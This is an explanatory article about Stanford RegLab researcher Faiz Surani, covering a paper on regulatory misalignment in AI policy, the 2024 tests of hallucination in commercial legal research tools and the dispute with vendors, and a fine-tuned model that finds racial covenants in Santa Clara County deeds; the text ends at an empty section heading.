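# Faiz Surani: research on AI and law at Stanford's RegLab

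## Career, the Stanford lab and an early paper on regulating AI

Faiz Surani is a Research Fellow at Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). He builds and tests artificial intelligence for legal and government work. His main projects at the lab are a 2024 test of commercial AI research tools for lawyers, a system that finds racial covenants (clauses in property deeds that bar people of certain races from buying or occupying the property), and the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which searches whole legal codes. Nearly all of his published work has co-authors.

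Little about his career is public. His name was on a RegLab policy brief by November 2023. In December 2024, the author note to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, gave his title as Research Fellow. Stanford Law School's *Faiz Surani* page gave the same title in November 2026. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also has a *Faiz Surani* page, which describes him as a data scientist at the lab and lists no articles by him. The two titles may well describe one job. Neither Stanford nor Lawfare gives his education or the date he joined the lab.

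Daniel E. Ho, who directs RegLab, is a professor of law and of political science at Stanford University, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. The lab describes its team as engineers, data scientists, social scientists and legal experts who work with public agencies, from federal departments down to cities. Philanthropic donors fund the work. The lab both builds tools and evaluates tools built by others. In September 2026, according to RegLab, it took on the independent evaluation of AskCA, an AI assistant that helps Californians find state and local services. In October 2026 it announced a project with Colorado and Maryland to develop a tool that speeds up enrolment for unemployment insurance. Surani has done both kinds of work. He helped test companies' tools for lawyers, and he worked on the deeds system and STARA, which RegLab researchers both built and evaluated.

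Surani's frequent co-authors come from several fields. Christopher Manning is a Stanford computer scientist and linguist, and Peter Henderson is a computer scientist who also trained in law. Mirac Suzgun works in computer science and law, and Matthew Dahl in political science and law. Varun Magesh and Lindsey Gailmard were among Surani's co-authors on the STARA brief, *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025). Gailmard, a postdoctoral scholar at the lab in 2024, also helped write the article on regulating AI.

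### Some terms from machine learning

Most of these projects rely on a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce and analyse language. It can attempt almost any task described in words, but it may do a specialised one badly. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task. To fine-tune a model to spot a certain kind of clause, for instance, researchers show it many clauses that people have already labelled and adjust it until its answers match the labels.

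Researchers use precision and recall to measure how well a system finds what they want. Precision is the share of the items it flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the items it should find that it does find. Suppose a county holds 1,000 deeds, 50 of which contain a racial covenant. A system flags 60 deeds, and 45 of them contain one, so it has raised 15 false alarms and missed 5 covenants. Its precision is 45 out of 60, or 75%, and its recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Either number alone can mislead. For example, a system that flagged all 1,000 deeds would have perfect recall but a precision of only 5%.

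### When rules miss their purpose

Surani's early work with the lab included a project on regulating AI. Neel Guha, a student of both law and computer science at Stanford, and Christie Lawrence, a graduate of its law school, led the project. It produced a policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, in November 2023, and a long article in the *George Washington Law Review* in December 2024. Surani is fifth of the article's eleven authors, so its views are those of the group.

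In AI research, the alignment problem is the worry that a system may pursue something other than what people want. Guha and colleagues argue that regulation can go wrong in the same way. A regulator turns a value that society holds, such as privacy or fairness, into an objective, which then changes how companies behave. Either step can go wrong. Guha and colleagues call this regulatory mismatch, or vertical misalignment.

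One of their examples is US guidance on employment discrimination, which treats it as a warning sign if an employer selects people from a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the majority group. Many companies have made that figure the target for their algorithms, and they commonly reach it by discarding information that correlates closely with race or sex. If the discarded information was also the best predictor of job performance, the algorithm meets the target but judges applicants less accurately. Another example is differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding statistical noise. The amount of protection depends on two numerical settings, and with large enough values there is none. A law that required differential privacy without specifying the settings would achieve very little.

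The other half of the problem is value conflict, or horizontal misalignment, in which two aims that may each be reasonable get in each other's way. For example, an agency needs data on race to learn whether a programme treats racial groups differently, but the Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to minimise the personal data they hold. When an executive order required agencies to assess racial equity in their programmes, 21 of 25 pointed to problems with data. This is better evidence than most in the article because it records what happened when agencies tried to serve both aims.

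The paper's opening example has held up less well. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, within an hour, chatbots had suggested four possible pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training and pointed the students to ways of making them. Guha and colleagues answer that browsing Wikipedia yields much the same pointers, and that controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials might do more good than controls on language models. Their reasoning is sound, because what matters is how much a model adds to what people can already look up. But they based their comparison on the ChatGPT of the time, and the amount a model adds can grow as models improve. They acknowledge that the risks of future versions might justify some restrictions.

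### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

The article assesses the technical and institutional feasibility of four common proposals. A proposal is technically feasible if agreed engineering methods exist for doing what the rule demands, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch could run the scheme. The article explicitly leaves out political feasibility, which is a large omission.

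Some obstacles apply to all four. Fewer than 1% of people who finished an AI doctorate in 2022 went into public service. At least eight federal agencies already regulate AI in their own areas, from medical devices to self-driving cars, and any new AI agency would have to absorb their powers or coordinate with them. It is also unclear who should be responsible for harm when one company develops a model and another builds it into a product.

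**Disclosure** rules require the developers or users of AI to publish information about it: whether an organisation uses AI, how a system performs, or why it reached a particular decision. These rules appear inexpensive because a regulator only has to say what it wants and companies collect it, but some of the information does not exist. Developers cannot reliably predict a system's effects before its release. Researchers do not agree on how to explain a complex model's answers, or on how to measure whether they have succeeded. Requiring explanations could push developers towards models that are easier to explain but less accurate.

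A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. An earlier academic inventory had taken about thirty Stanford students more than a year. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published an inventory, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial recognition system for travellers. Much of the confusion was over what counts as AI, and a rule for private companies would raise the same question.

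The authors recommend disclosing information when people have a choice to make, in a form they can understand, act on and check. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnostic system gains more from its error rate than from a description of its training data. Checking is the weak point, and the authors cite government auditors who concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 American nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry itself.

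**Registration** gives information to the government, and most proposals would ban the use of unregistered models. Someone must then decide which models have to register. Size is easy to measure, either by a model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or by the computation used to train it. But smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, so a fixed size threshold soon misses systems that lawmakers meant to cover. Tests of a model's abilities also have gaps. A developer can fine-tune a model after release or connect it to other software, which can push it past a threshold it was previously under. A developer who wants to avoid registration could also alter a model so that it scores below the threshold but keeps its abilities. The paper cites Nvidia, which responded to a US export ban on powerful computer chips by designing slower ones that fell below the threshold.

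The workload is another problem, since Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held over 120,000 of them when the paper was written. Registers can also go unenforced. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55% broke federal reporting rules that carry possible penalties of thousands of dollars a day, and officials had avoided punishing anyone.

Guha and colleagues support registration where it informs a decision the government has to make. They think it is most promising as a foundation for other measures. If each model has an official identity, an agency can tell whether ten reports of harm concern one system or ten. They also suggest that developers register their tests before release, along with the data and measures they use, as sponsors of clinical trials do, to make the results harder to manipulate. They add that the burden should not fall on outside researchers and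 open-source developers, who produce much of what the public knows about large models.

**Licensing** goes further, because the government must approve a company or a model before it may operate. Approval requires a test that resembles real use. Engineers can design crash tests because they know how cars crash, but a foundation model, which learns general patterns from broad data and can serve many purposes, has no settled use when it is approved. Developers also update models often, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new licence.

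The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most relevant experience. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, and it had begun to explore plans that would let one approval cover a limited range of later changes. But most of its experience is with narrow-purpose devices, and the authors doubt that its methods and timetable would suit the most advanced general models.

They worry more about competition. Big companies can afford a licence more easily than small ones, and they can lobby over its terms. The article cites a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, but that figure covers all research and development, so it is weak evidence of what a licence costs. A more telling example is a bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which would license only platforms with many users and high sales. OpenAI was fairly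 obscure before it released ChatGPT, so such a rule would not have covered it then. The authors suggest that governments first run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, so that both sides learn what a licence should require.

Auditing means checking a system against a standard, and AI mostly lacks such standards. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of AI hiring tools, then twice delayed enforcement after receiving many comments and requests for clarification. Standards bodies could fill the gap, but they are slow. US government research on automated fingerprint matching began in 1967, a standard on fingerprint ridges followed in 1986, and officials did not start taking all ten fingerprints at every visa post and US airport until 2008. Keeping one engineer in the standards process can also cost a company over $300,000 a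 year.

Even with a standard in place, much depends on who does the audit, and the article cites experiments to support this. In randomised trials of environmental audits, auditors reported more truthfully when government funds paid them than when the audited company did. Training also matters, since health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation. Using government auditors would remove the conflict of interest created by companies paying their own auditors, but the authors judge that the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that some proposals name, lacks the capacity for a full programme. They prefer audits of discrete systems with a specific use, without a new audit after every small update, and they want the government to explore ways to oversee private auditors.

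### How far the advice goes

The general recommendation is to learn more before regulating heavily. In the 2023 brief, Guha and colleagues asked policymakers to start by improving the government's understanding of the risks and reliability of AI systems. The article proposes adverse event reporting modeled on the FDA's public system for drugs, an idea RegLab returned to in a separate brief in June 2025. The article also advises against a new agency for all of AI and warns policymakers not to assume that private bodies can turn words like "fairness" into neutral technical rules.

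The measures the authors prefer are more demanding than they look, and face some of the obstacles the article describes, on a smaller scale. Reports of harm are of limited use until someone can match them to particular models, a task the article assigns to registration. Overseeing private auditors requires the same scarce experts whose shortage is an objection to the other schemes.

The article also fairly reports an argument about timing made by supporters of licensing. Researchers at OpenAI have proposed that developers of the most advanced models may need a licence before training one. By the time of release, someone may have stolen or leaked the model, or the company may be using it internally with no plan to sell it. Reports of adverse events come only after the harm, which is tolerable for a faulty hiring tool but much less so for a catastrophe. The article's answer is mainly practical.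 Machine-learning research has no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, so a regulator would not know which models to stop. Waiting would still be no safer, even though this problem makes a licence very hard to draft.

Views also differ on international rivalry. Guha and colleagues say strict rules could damage competitiveness, among other things. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safeguards to win an AI race. Abiri thinks AI does pose national security problems and calls for stronger regulation. Abiri opposes deregulation in general, while Guha and colleagues object more to badly designed rules than to rules as such. They would probably disagree about what to do until good designs are available.

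Legislators have acted while the debate continues. California has enacted a form of disclosure, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but it may not last. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* discusses proposals to override state AI laws while sparing "generally applicable" ones, a term that is supposed to mean laws that do not single out AI. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes registration through a database of systems in certain sensitive areas, such as law enforcement. It also requires checks against common technical standards, which some scholars regard as effectively an audit requirement. New York City's audit law predates the article. For licensing, Guha and colleagues list a Microsoft blueprint and two sets of proposals from senators. The existing licences they describe are the FDA's, and the agency approved its first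 AI device in 1995.

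## Testing whether AI legal research tools invent law, 2024 to 2026

In May 2023 a Manhattan lawyer became notorious for a court brief that ChatGPT had largely written. The brief cited decisions that did not exist, the judge called them "bogus", and the lawyer faced sanctions. When a language model produces false text that reads like fact, it is usually called hallucination. Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned the danger of hallucination in his annual report on the federal courts that year.

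RegLab researchers first measured the problem in general-purpose models. In "Large Legal Fictions", Matthew Dahl, Varun Magesh, Mirac Suzgun and Daniel Ho asked each of three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) more than 200,000 questions. These ranged from simple ones, such as who wrote an opinion, to harder ones, such as whether two cases conflict. According to *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the models hallucinated on 69% to 88% of specific legal queries, and most did no better than guessing on how two cases relate. The group's later work gives the overall range as 58% to 82%. Surani is not an author of the study, but Dahl and his colleagues thank him in the published version for discussion and feedback.

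Companies that sell research tools to lawyers said they had largely solved the problem of hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". By January 2024 at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms were using some form of AI, yet the vendors had published no clear evidence for these claims. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), which lists Magesh and Surani as equal contributors.

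### How RAG works, and why law is hard for it

RAG has two steps. In the first, retrieval, the system searches a database for documents relevant to the question. It may match keywords or convert the question and documents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together for texts with similar meanings. In the second, generation, a language model writes an answer using the question and the retrieved documents. If a lawyer asks what year a court decided an obscure case, a model without retrieval may give a believable but wrong year. A RAG system looks up the case first, so the model only has to find the year in the retrieved text.

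Most legal questions are harder than that, and Magesh and colleagues give three reasons why RAG falls short. First, retrieval is difficult because judges build up the law over many opinions. The answer may be spread across several, or a new question may have no settled answer. Second, a document can closely match the wording of a question and still not apply, because it comes from another state or an earlier period, or because a higher court has since overruled it. Third, the model has to do more than summarize when it writes the answer. It has to combine facts, rules and holdings (what courts decided) from texts that lawyers wrote for other lawyers.

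In one exchange, Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, made errors in both its search and its answer. The researchers asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case by a different judge, so the citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case exists. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. The model then described the case in a way that implied a third judge had written the opinion.

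### What counts as a hallucination

Because a real citation can still mislead, the study grades each answer on both correctness (whether it is factually right and relevant) and groundedness (whether its main claims cite legal sources that support them). For example, if a tool is asked whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, an answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is correct and grounded. If the answer instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is correct but misgrounded. If it cites nothing, it is ungrounded.

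An answer counts as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, a broader definition than the companies used. It is accurate if it is both correct and grounded, and incomplete if the tool refuses to answer or gives a correct answer without sources. In Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), Surani and Ho wrote that misgrounded answers may be more harmful than outright invention, because people may place undeserved trust in a source that looks authoritative.

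### Questions and grading

The team wrote or collected 202 questions and preregistered them on 22 March 2024. This publicly fixed the questions before the evaluation began, so the team could not choose ones they already knew the tools would fail. They later reworded a few to draw out a factual answer, and the hallucination rates are much the same when those questions are excluded.

Of the 202 questions, 80 were general legal research, including bar exam practice questions. Another 70 depended on place or time, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals region, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts about cases. The other 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel. Twenty of the 202 came from LegalBench,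 a collection of legal reasoning tests that Surani had also helped build.

The researchers pasted the questions by hand into three commercial tools: Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool search cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4 without a database.

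People graded every answer, since checking a citation meant reading the source and judging its legal weight. One of three graders scored each answer first. A fourth, who had neither seen those scores nor discussed them with the others, then graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the first score on 85.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.77 here, which is good for a task this complicated.

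### Results

AI for Lawyers' *Trust But Verify* lists the rates that the paper shows in a chart:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% |

All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, partly because they gave more incomplete answers. When incomplete answers are excluded, only Lexis+ AI was clearly more trustworthy than GPT-4. About 21% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw, 46% for Practical Law and 47% for GPT-4. The comparison also slightly disadvantages GPT-4, because the researchers instructed it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

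Hallucination rates were slightly higher on questions about a particular place or time, but also high on general research questions. The tools did best on questions with false premises. Given a false premise about deadlines under the False Claims Act, for example, Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the amended statute. The grading was more generous on these questions, since a refusal counted as correct if the tool said it had found no relevant sources.

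Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one false statement, so longer answers are more likely to count. If the two tools had made errors at the same rate per word, Westlaw's hallucination rate would have been about 26%. It was 33%, so length explains only about half of the gap between the two tools' rates.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often found useful documents but misinterpreted them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. One answer credited a court with recognising players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing the defendant's announcement. Another described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which is impossible.

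The researchers also saw Westlaw's tool repeat a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, the safeguard against citing bad law also kept users from seeing which claims relied on it and most needed checking.

When asked what standard courts apply to abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The right answer is now rational basis review, which is much easier for a state to pass. The tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that still stands, but it had taken the old test from that case's description of *Casey*. A lawyer who only checked that *Reynolds* was real and still valid would have missed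 the error.

The team asked this question as a trial before building its set, so the rates above don't include the answer. It later registered a similar question, the only registered one it had already tried on a tool. Ask Practical Law AI also presented the undue burden test as current law, citing three articles that all discuss the overruling.

### The dispute over the first version

The first version, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's research tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported criticism that the study compared "apples and oranges". The researchers had also quoted the "nearly zero" claim without making clear that the executive, Mike Dahn, was talking about the Westlaw tool. Greg Lambert, a law firm's knowledge officer, gave the Westlaw tool one of the paper's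 example questions, which wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*. The tool corrected the premise, which Ask Practical Law AI had accepted.

Ho replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. In a statement carried by Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company said of Practical Law that researching primary law was "not its intended use". That was a fair objection to testing Practical Law in place of Westlaw. But Thomson Reuters also marketed the database as a way to get accurate answers in all major areas of practice, so the test was still relevant to its customers.

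Thomson Reuters then gave the team access to the Westlaw tool, and they ran the questions on it between 23 and 27 May. The revision of 3 June, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), added the tool's 33% hallucination rate. LawNext pointed out in *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) that this was nearly double the rate for Lexis+ AI. The Westlaw tool, which critics had wanted in the study, was more accurate than Practical Law but hallucinated more.

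Dahn, replying for Thomson Reuters, said the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. He suggested that the researchers had asked kinds of questions customers rarely or never ask. He also pointed to a notice, on the tool's homepage since launch, that the tool could make mistakes.

His explanation may account for part of the difference. Magesh and colleagues made their questions deliberately challenging, and they accept that their rates do not estimate how often the tools go wrong in everyday use. But even if every incomplete answer had counted as accurate, Westlaw's tool would have scored only 67%. According to a blog quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the companies have not published their internal data, so nobody outside can check the 90% figure.

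In the original interview, Dahn's "nearly zero" claim was about made-up case names and statutes. The 33% figure also includes real cases that the tool misread, so it does not directly refute him. It does show that a promise this narrow gives a lawyer little assurance that an answer is right.

LexisNexis also defended its claims. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis found far fewer hallucinations and that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly. He said the company's promise applied to linked citations, which a user can open and check, and that an upgrade in late April, after the tests, had addressed many of the problems. But on 1 June the company used the results for marketing, publishing *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), which advertised an accuracy rate more than three times that of Thomson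 Reuters' product, Practical Law.

Both sides wanted more testing but disagreed about who should run it. Thomson Reuters wanted industry to help set the benchmarks and definitions, and proposed a consortium with the Stanford team. Magesh and colleagues consider vendor-led tests useful but far from adequate, and would rather have professional bodies or other independent parties run them. Their case is stronger, because a company could refuse access to the disputed product. They also suggest that a tool for one well-defined legal task may be much easier to evaluate than a chatbot that accepts any question. RegLab's later system STARA is such a tool.

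The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2025. The researchers released their questions, answers and grades, but withheld a random half of the data so that future models could not memorise the whole test.

### Later tests and court filings

The 17% and 33% error rates are for products as they were in spring 2024, not those on sale in 2026. LexisNexis released a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August. LLRX advises caution in applying the study to current tools.

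Evidence is mixed on whether the underlying models are improving. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review of published studies, describes fairly consistent improvement with each generation. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, reports less consistent progress. They gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The early GPT-4o models were much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than those GPT-4o models, with a hallucination rate of 6.57%. Newer models also cited more cases, and less familiar ones, which take longer to check.

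This is the more direct evidence on invented citations, but it covers free chatbots, and OpenAI has since released newer models. It counts faulty citations, whereas the 2024 study counted faulty answers, so the percentages are not comparable. Surani was not an author, though Peter Henderson is one of his regular collaborators.

Courts are seeing many more of these errors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court cases involving them. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put his count at 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. According to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the count had passed 1,200 by April 2026, with about 800 from US courts. A federal court had recently ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. The counts include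 only errors that someone noticed, so some of the growth may reflect closer checking, and they do not show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors.

Ho and five co-authors, not including Surani, have studied how common such filings are. In November 2026 Stanford HAI reported that the researchers had used known hallucination cases to calibrate software that detects AI writing, then tracked AI use in four state courts. In two California counties, more than a third of the year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use, though this does not mean that those lawsuits contain invented law.

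In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a lawyer's briefs, at least one of which had been prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, a specialist legal tool. The cited cases were real, but the court said this did not excuse him. He had relied on staff to supervise the AI's work, and the court held that a lawyer must check it. One case does not show how often CoCounsel makes mistakes, but Magesh and colleagues had warned that this kind of error is harder to spot than an invented case.

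AI may also help check legal writing for errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from federal appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. They combined these with some existing test material to make a set of 1,300 items. When GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web, it caught 82.8% of the errors, including every non-existent case and 84% of the passages that misrepresented a real one. It also found more than ten genuine citation mistakes that the human authors had missed.

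It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Liu and colleagues therefore want courts to consider giving free access to the official versions of opinions. That would also help people without lawyers, who submit many of the faulty filings and often cannot afford Westlaw or Lexis.

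## Finding racial covenants in millions of property deeds, 2024 to 2025

Racial covenants kept people out of property because of their race. A 1940 deed from Santa Clara County, California, barred anyone who wasn't white from living on the land "except as servants of residents". Such clauses generally bind later owners as well as the first buyer.

Covenants became more common after 1917, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Buchanan v. Warley* that cities could not zone neighbourhoods by race. White landowners used private contracts to segregate neighbourhoods instead. The real estate industry, in its national code of ethics, told agents not to bring in buyers whose race would lower local property values, and the Federal Housing Administration made covenants a condition of insuring mortgages.

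In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court held that courts could not enforce racial covenants. Sood and Ehrman-Solberg point out in *The Long Shadow of Housing Discrimination* that the ruling did not prohibit them entirely, and some sellers kept writing them. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 made the covenants illegal but did not remove them from deeds already on file. Most states that have acted since then leave it to homeowners to request a change. California began doing this in 1999, and by 2021 Santa Clara County had received only a handful of requests.

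A racial covenant can do harm even when it is unenforceable. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a man in Richmond, Virginia, who cited one in 2002 when he refused to sell his home to an African American woman.

In 2021 California passed Assembly Bill 1466, which requires all 58 counties to search for unlawful covenants themselves and redact them. Each county must keep the unredacted originals, and its lawyers must review every redaction. A county is not liable for clauses it misses or redacts by mistake. A $2 fee on certain recorded documents helps pay for the work, but it expires at the end of 2027.

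Santa Clara County, home to Silicon Valley, has 24 million property records with 84 million pages, some from the 1850s. In a trial in late 2022, two county employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 racial covenants. Los Angeles County agreed to pay a company $8 million to search its records over seven years. Santa Clara County instead began working with RegLab in October 2022.

Surani and Mirac Suzgun led the research, and their co-authors included Christopher Manning, Peter Henderson and Daniel Ho. They first released their results in October 2024. Their 2025 paper, *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, covered 5.2 million pages. The final version, published under the same title in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2026, covers 7.2 million pages and revises several of the findings.

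### How the system works

California law makes counties charge for copies of deeds, and buying all 7.2 million pages might have cost over $20 million. The county agreed to share its scans with RegLab while keeping ownership of the records. The researchers used deeds from 1902 to 1980. They left out earlier deeds because they found no software that could read the handwriting well, and later deeds because those contain private details such as Social Security numbers.

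The first step is optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the image of each page into text. A contractor had scanned the county's microfiche more than a decade earlier, and the images were poor. Tesseract, the most popular free OCR program, dropped words and jumbled passages, so the team switched to another, docTR. Some errors remained, such as "Causasan" for "Caucasian".

To train a model, the researchers gathered pages from Santa Clara and from counties in Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania, because the wording of covenants varies by place and period. They chose the first 3,000 pages by searching for words such as "Mongolian" and "Asiatic", and a data-labelling company helped to mark the covenants. After training a model on these pages, the team checked every page it flagged and a sample of the rest, then trained the next model on the corrected labels. The final collection had 3,801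 pages, 79% of which contained a covenant.

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open language model that anyone can download and run, on 80% of these pages. The fine-tuned model answers whether a page contains a racial covenant and, if so, copies out the clause. It gives one numerical score to "yes" and another to "no", which the researchers convert into a confidence level:

confidence = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

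If "yes" and "no" score equally, the confidence is 50%. The system reports a covenant only when the confidence is at least 75%, which requires "yes" to score about 1.1 higher than "no".

County staff need to see the clause on the original page, but the model's copy may differ slightly from the OCR text, so the system compares the copy with every stretch of text of the same length on the page and picks the closest match. Because the OCR program records the position of each character, the system can draw a box around the clause on the scanned image.

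The next step is to find the property. The old deeds have no modern address or parcel number, but many cite a developer's map by its name, book and page. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini extracts the reference, and the system looks it up in the county surveyor's index and digital maps. Where the digital maps had gaps, the researchers searched scans of old maps by hand. In the final version, they placed about 82% of the properties to within several blocks. They found no mistakes in a sample of 50, though that could easily happen with an error rate of a few per cent.

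The county recorder's staff review the system's results and send them to the county's lawyers, who approve or reject each proposed redaction, or ask for corrections. The system does not redact anything itself. By the final version, lawyers had confirmed over 5,200 covenants.

### Accuracy

The researchers held back 739 labelled pages for testing, about 70% of which contained a covenant. They compared the fine-tuned model with a plain keyword search, a "fuzzy" search that tolerates misspellings, and GPT-3.5, which they tested with and without two worked examples in its instructions.

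| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Fuzzy keyword search | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 99.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 100% | 99.4% |

On the test pages, the fine-tuned model had no false positives and missed fewer than 1% of the covenants. Keyword search wrongly flagged 28.9% of the pages without a covenant. Still, 91% of the pages it flagged had one, because most of the test pages did. In the county's archive, fewer than 2 pages in 1,000 contain a covenant, so the same false positive rate would produce about two million false positives. The real number would probably be much lower, because the test pages included many that a keyword search or an earlier model had already misclassified. But even a small error rate matters when lawyers must review every result.

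The test may also overstate the model's recall. The team found most of its examples through keywords or earlier models, so the test was unlikely to include covenants that both methods had missed. The 99.4% figure is good evidence that the model finds covenants with typical wording, but weaker evidence that it finds unusual ones.

When the researchers ran the system on the whole archive, the model wrongly flagged some clauses from the 1970s that banned racial discrimination. The test had not revealed this problem because its Santa Clara pages were all from before the 1940s. More than 90% of the false alarms from the later period had a confidence below 75%, and no known covenant did, so a 75% threshold removed most of them. The researchers then checked a random sample of 200 remaining results and found two false alarms, a precision of about 99%. This figure is more informative than the perfect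 test score because it comes from the archive itself. Recall is much harder to check by sampling, since 200 unflagged pages would almost certainly contain no covenants.

### Costs

| Method | 5.2 million pages (2025 version) | 7.2 million pages (2026 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral | $258, 6 days | $356, 7.25 days |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | $13,634, 3.63 days | $18,768, 4.98 days |
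| GPT-4 Turbo | $47,944, 3.63 days | $65,998, 4.98 days |
| One person reading | about $1.4 million, 9.89 years | about $1.9 million, 13.6 years |

The estimates for manual work assume one page a minute at California's minimum wage of $16 an hour. At that speed, 5.2 million pages take 86,667 hours. Dividing this by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 9.89 years, so the table assumes that one person reads 24 hours a day. A full-time worker, at 2,080 hours a year, would need about 42 years. The 7.2 million pages would take about 120,000 hours, or 58 years of full-time work.

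In Stanford HAI's announcement, *Stanford RegLab, Princeton, and the County of Santa Clara Collaborate* (2024), Surani said the team expected the system to "save 86,500 person hours", at under 2% of the price of similar proprietary models. The announcement refers to 5.2 million deed records, but that is the number of pages, and a deed averages two and a half pages.

The fine-tuned model's cost is 2% of GPT-3.5's when every GPT-3.5 request includes two examples. Without the examples, GPT-3.5 would have cost $4,794 and missed almost a quarter of the covenants. The fine-tuned model's cost is about 5% of that amount. The prices are from mid-2024, and the comparison leaves out GPT-4o mini, the newer model that the team used for mapping.

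The $258 appears to exclude OCR, which took 215 hours on four graphics processors, longer than the six days in the table. It also excludes the researchers' time, labelling and legal review, so it is a poor guide to the cost of building such a system. A county that reuses this system avoids much of that expense.

Another advantage of an open model is that a county can run it on its own computers without sending millions of records to an outside company. The mapping step is an exception because it uses GPT-4o mini, which runs only on servers belonging to OpenAI or its partners.

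### Covenants in Santa Clara County

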